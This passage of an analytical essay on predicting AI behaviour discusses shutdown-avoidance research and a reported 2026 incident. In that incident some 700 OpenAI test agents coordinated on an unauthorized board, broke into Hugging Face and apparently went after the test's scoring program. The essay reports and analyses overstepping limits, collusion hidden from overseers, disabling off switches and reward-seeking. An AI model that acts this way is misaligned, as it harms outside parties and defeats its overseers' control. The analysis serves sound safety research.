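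Rajamanoharan and Nanda supplied such a control, and it changed the conclusion. The criticism is limited, however, because an ape that only appears to use language does no harm, whereas a system that disables its off switch after misjudging its instructions has still disabled it. The intuition about self-preservation led to a correct prediction of the behaviour but was wrong about the cause, at least in the simplest case. The cause matters to a forecaster because it determines the remedy, and here adding one sentence was enough to fix the behaviour in three models.

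### The Hugging Face incident

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for skill at hacking broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than steal the answers.

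Nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company. An observer taking the intentional stance could still have predicted the general direction of their behaviour by supposing that they wanted a high score and believed that something useful lay outside the test. It would have been badly wrong to expect them to stay within the test on the grounds that tools do only what people ask.

What the models sought fits some accounts of their goals better than others. A drive for survival or lasting power would have given them reasons to copy themselves or keep control of what they had reached, and METR's description of their motive does not support such a drive. An assigned goal explains more, since access to another system could help with the test, but an agent that only wanted to finish the assigned task would most obviously have sought the answers. An interest in the scorer is closer to Paul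 Christiano's expectation that varied training would lead a system to want reward itself, because scoring programs were common to much of these models' training, while the answers differed every time.

The character account can explain part of this behavior. A hacking test evokes the character of a hacker, and people who enter hacking contests look for weaknesses in the rules. The account explains the scale less well, because a conscientious assistant should have objected somewhere in 70,000 messages, though perhaps some did. Around 500 agents did not join, which counts against the view that the weights contain one fixed aim active in every copy, although some of the 500 may never have seen the plan or had the chance to act on it.

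The incident also bears on the idea that failures of capable AI will be scattered and accidental. Hägele and colleagues compared separate runs and found that long attempts went wrong in different ways. Suppose that one agent in a hundred would have hit on this aim alone. Among 1,200 isolated agents, about 12 would have pursued it, and the others would have made other mistakes or none. Once the agents could read one another's messages, hundreds could adopt an aim that one of them had hit on by accident. A developer who tests agents one at a time would not see this, and could measure a rate of misbehaviour that was accurate for isolated agents but much too low for the group.
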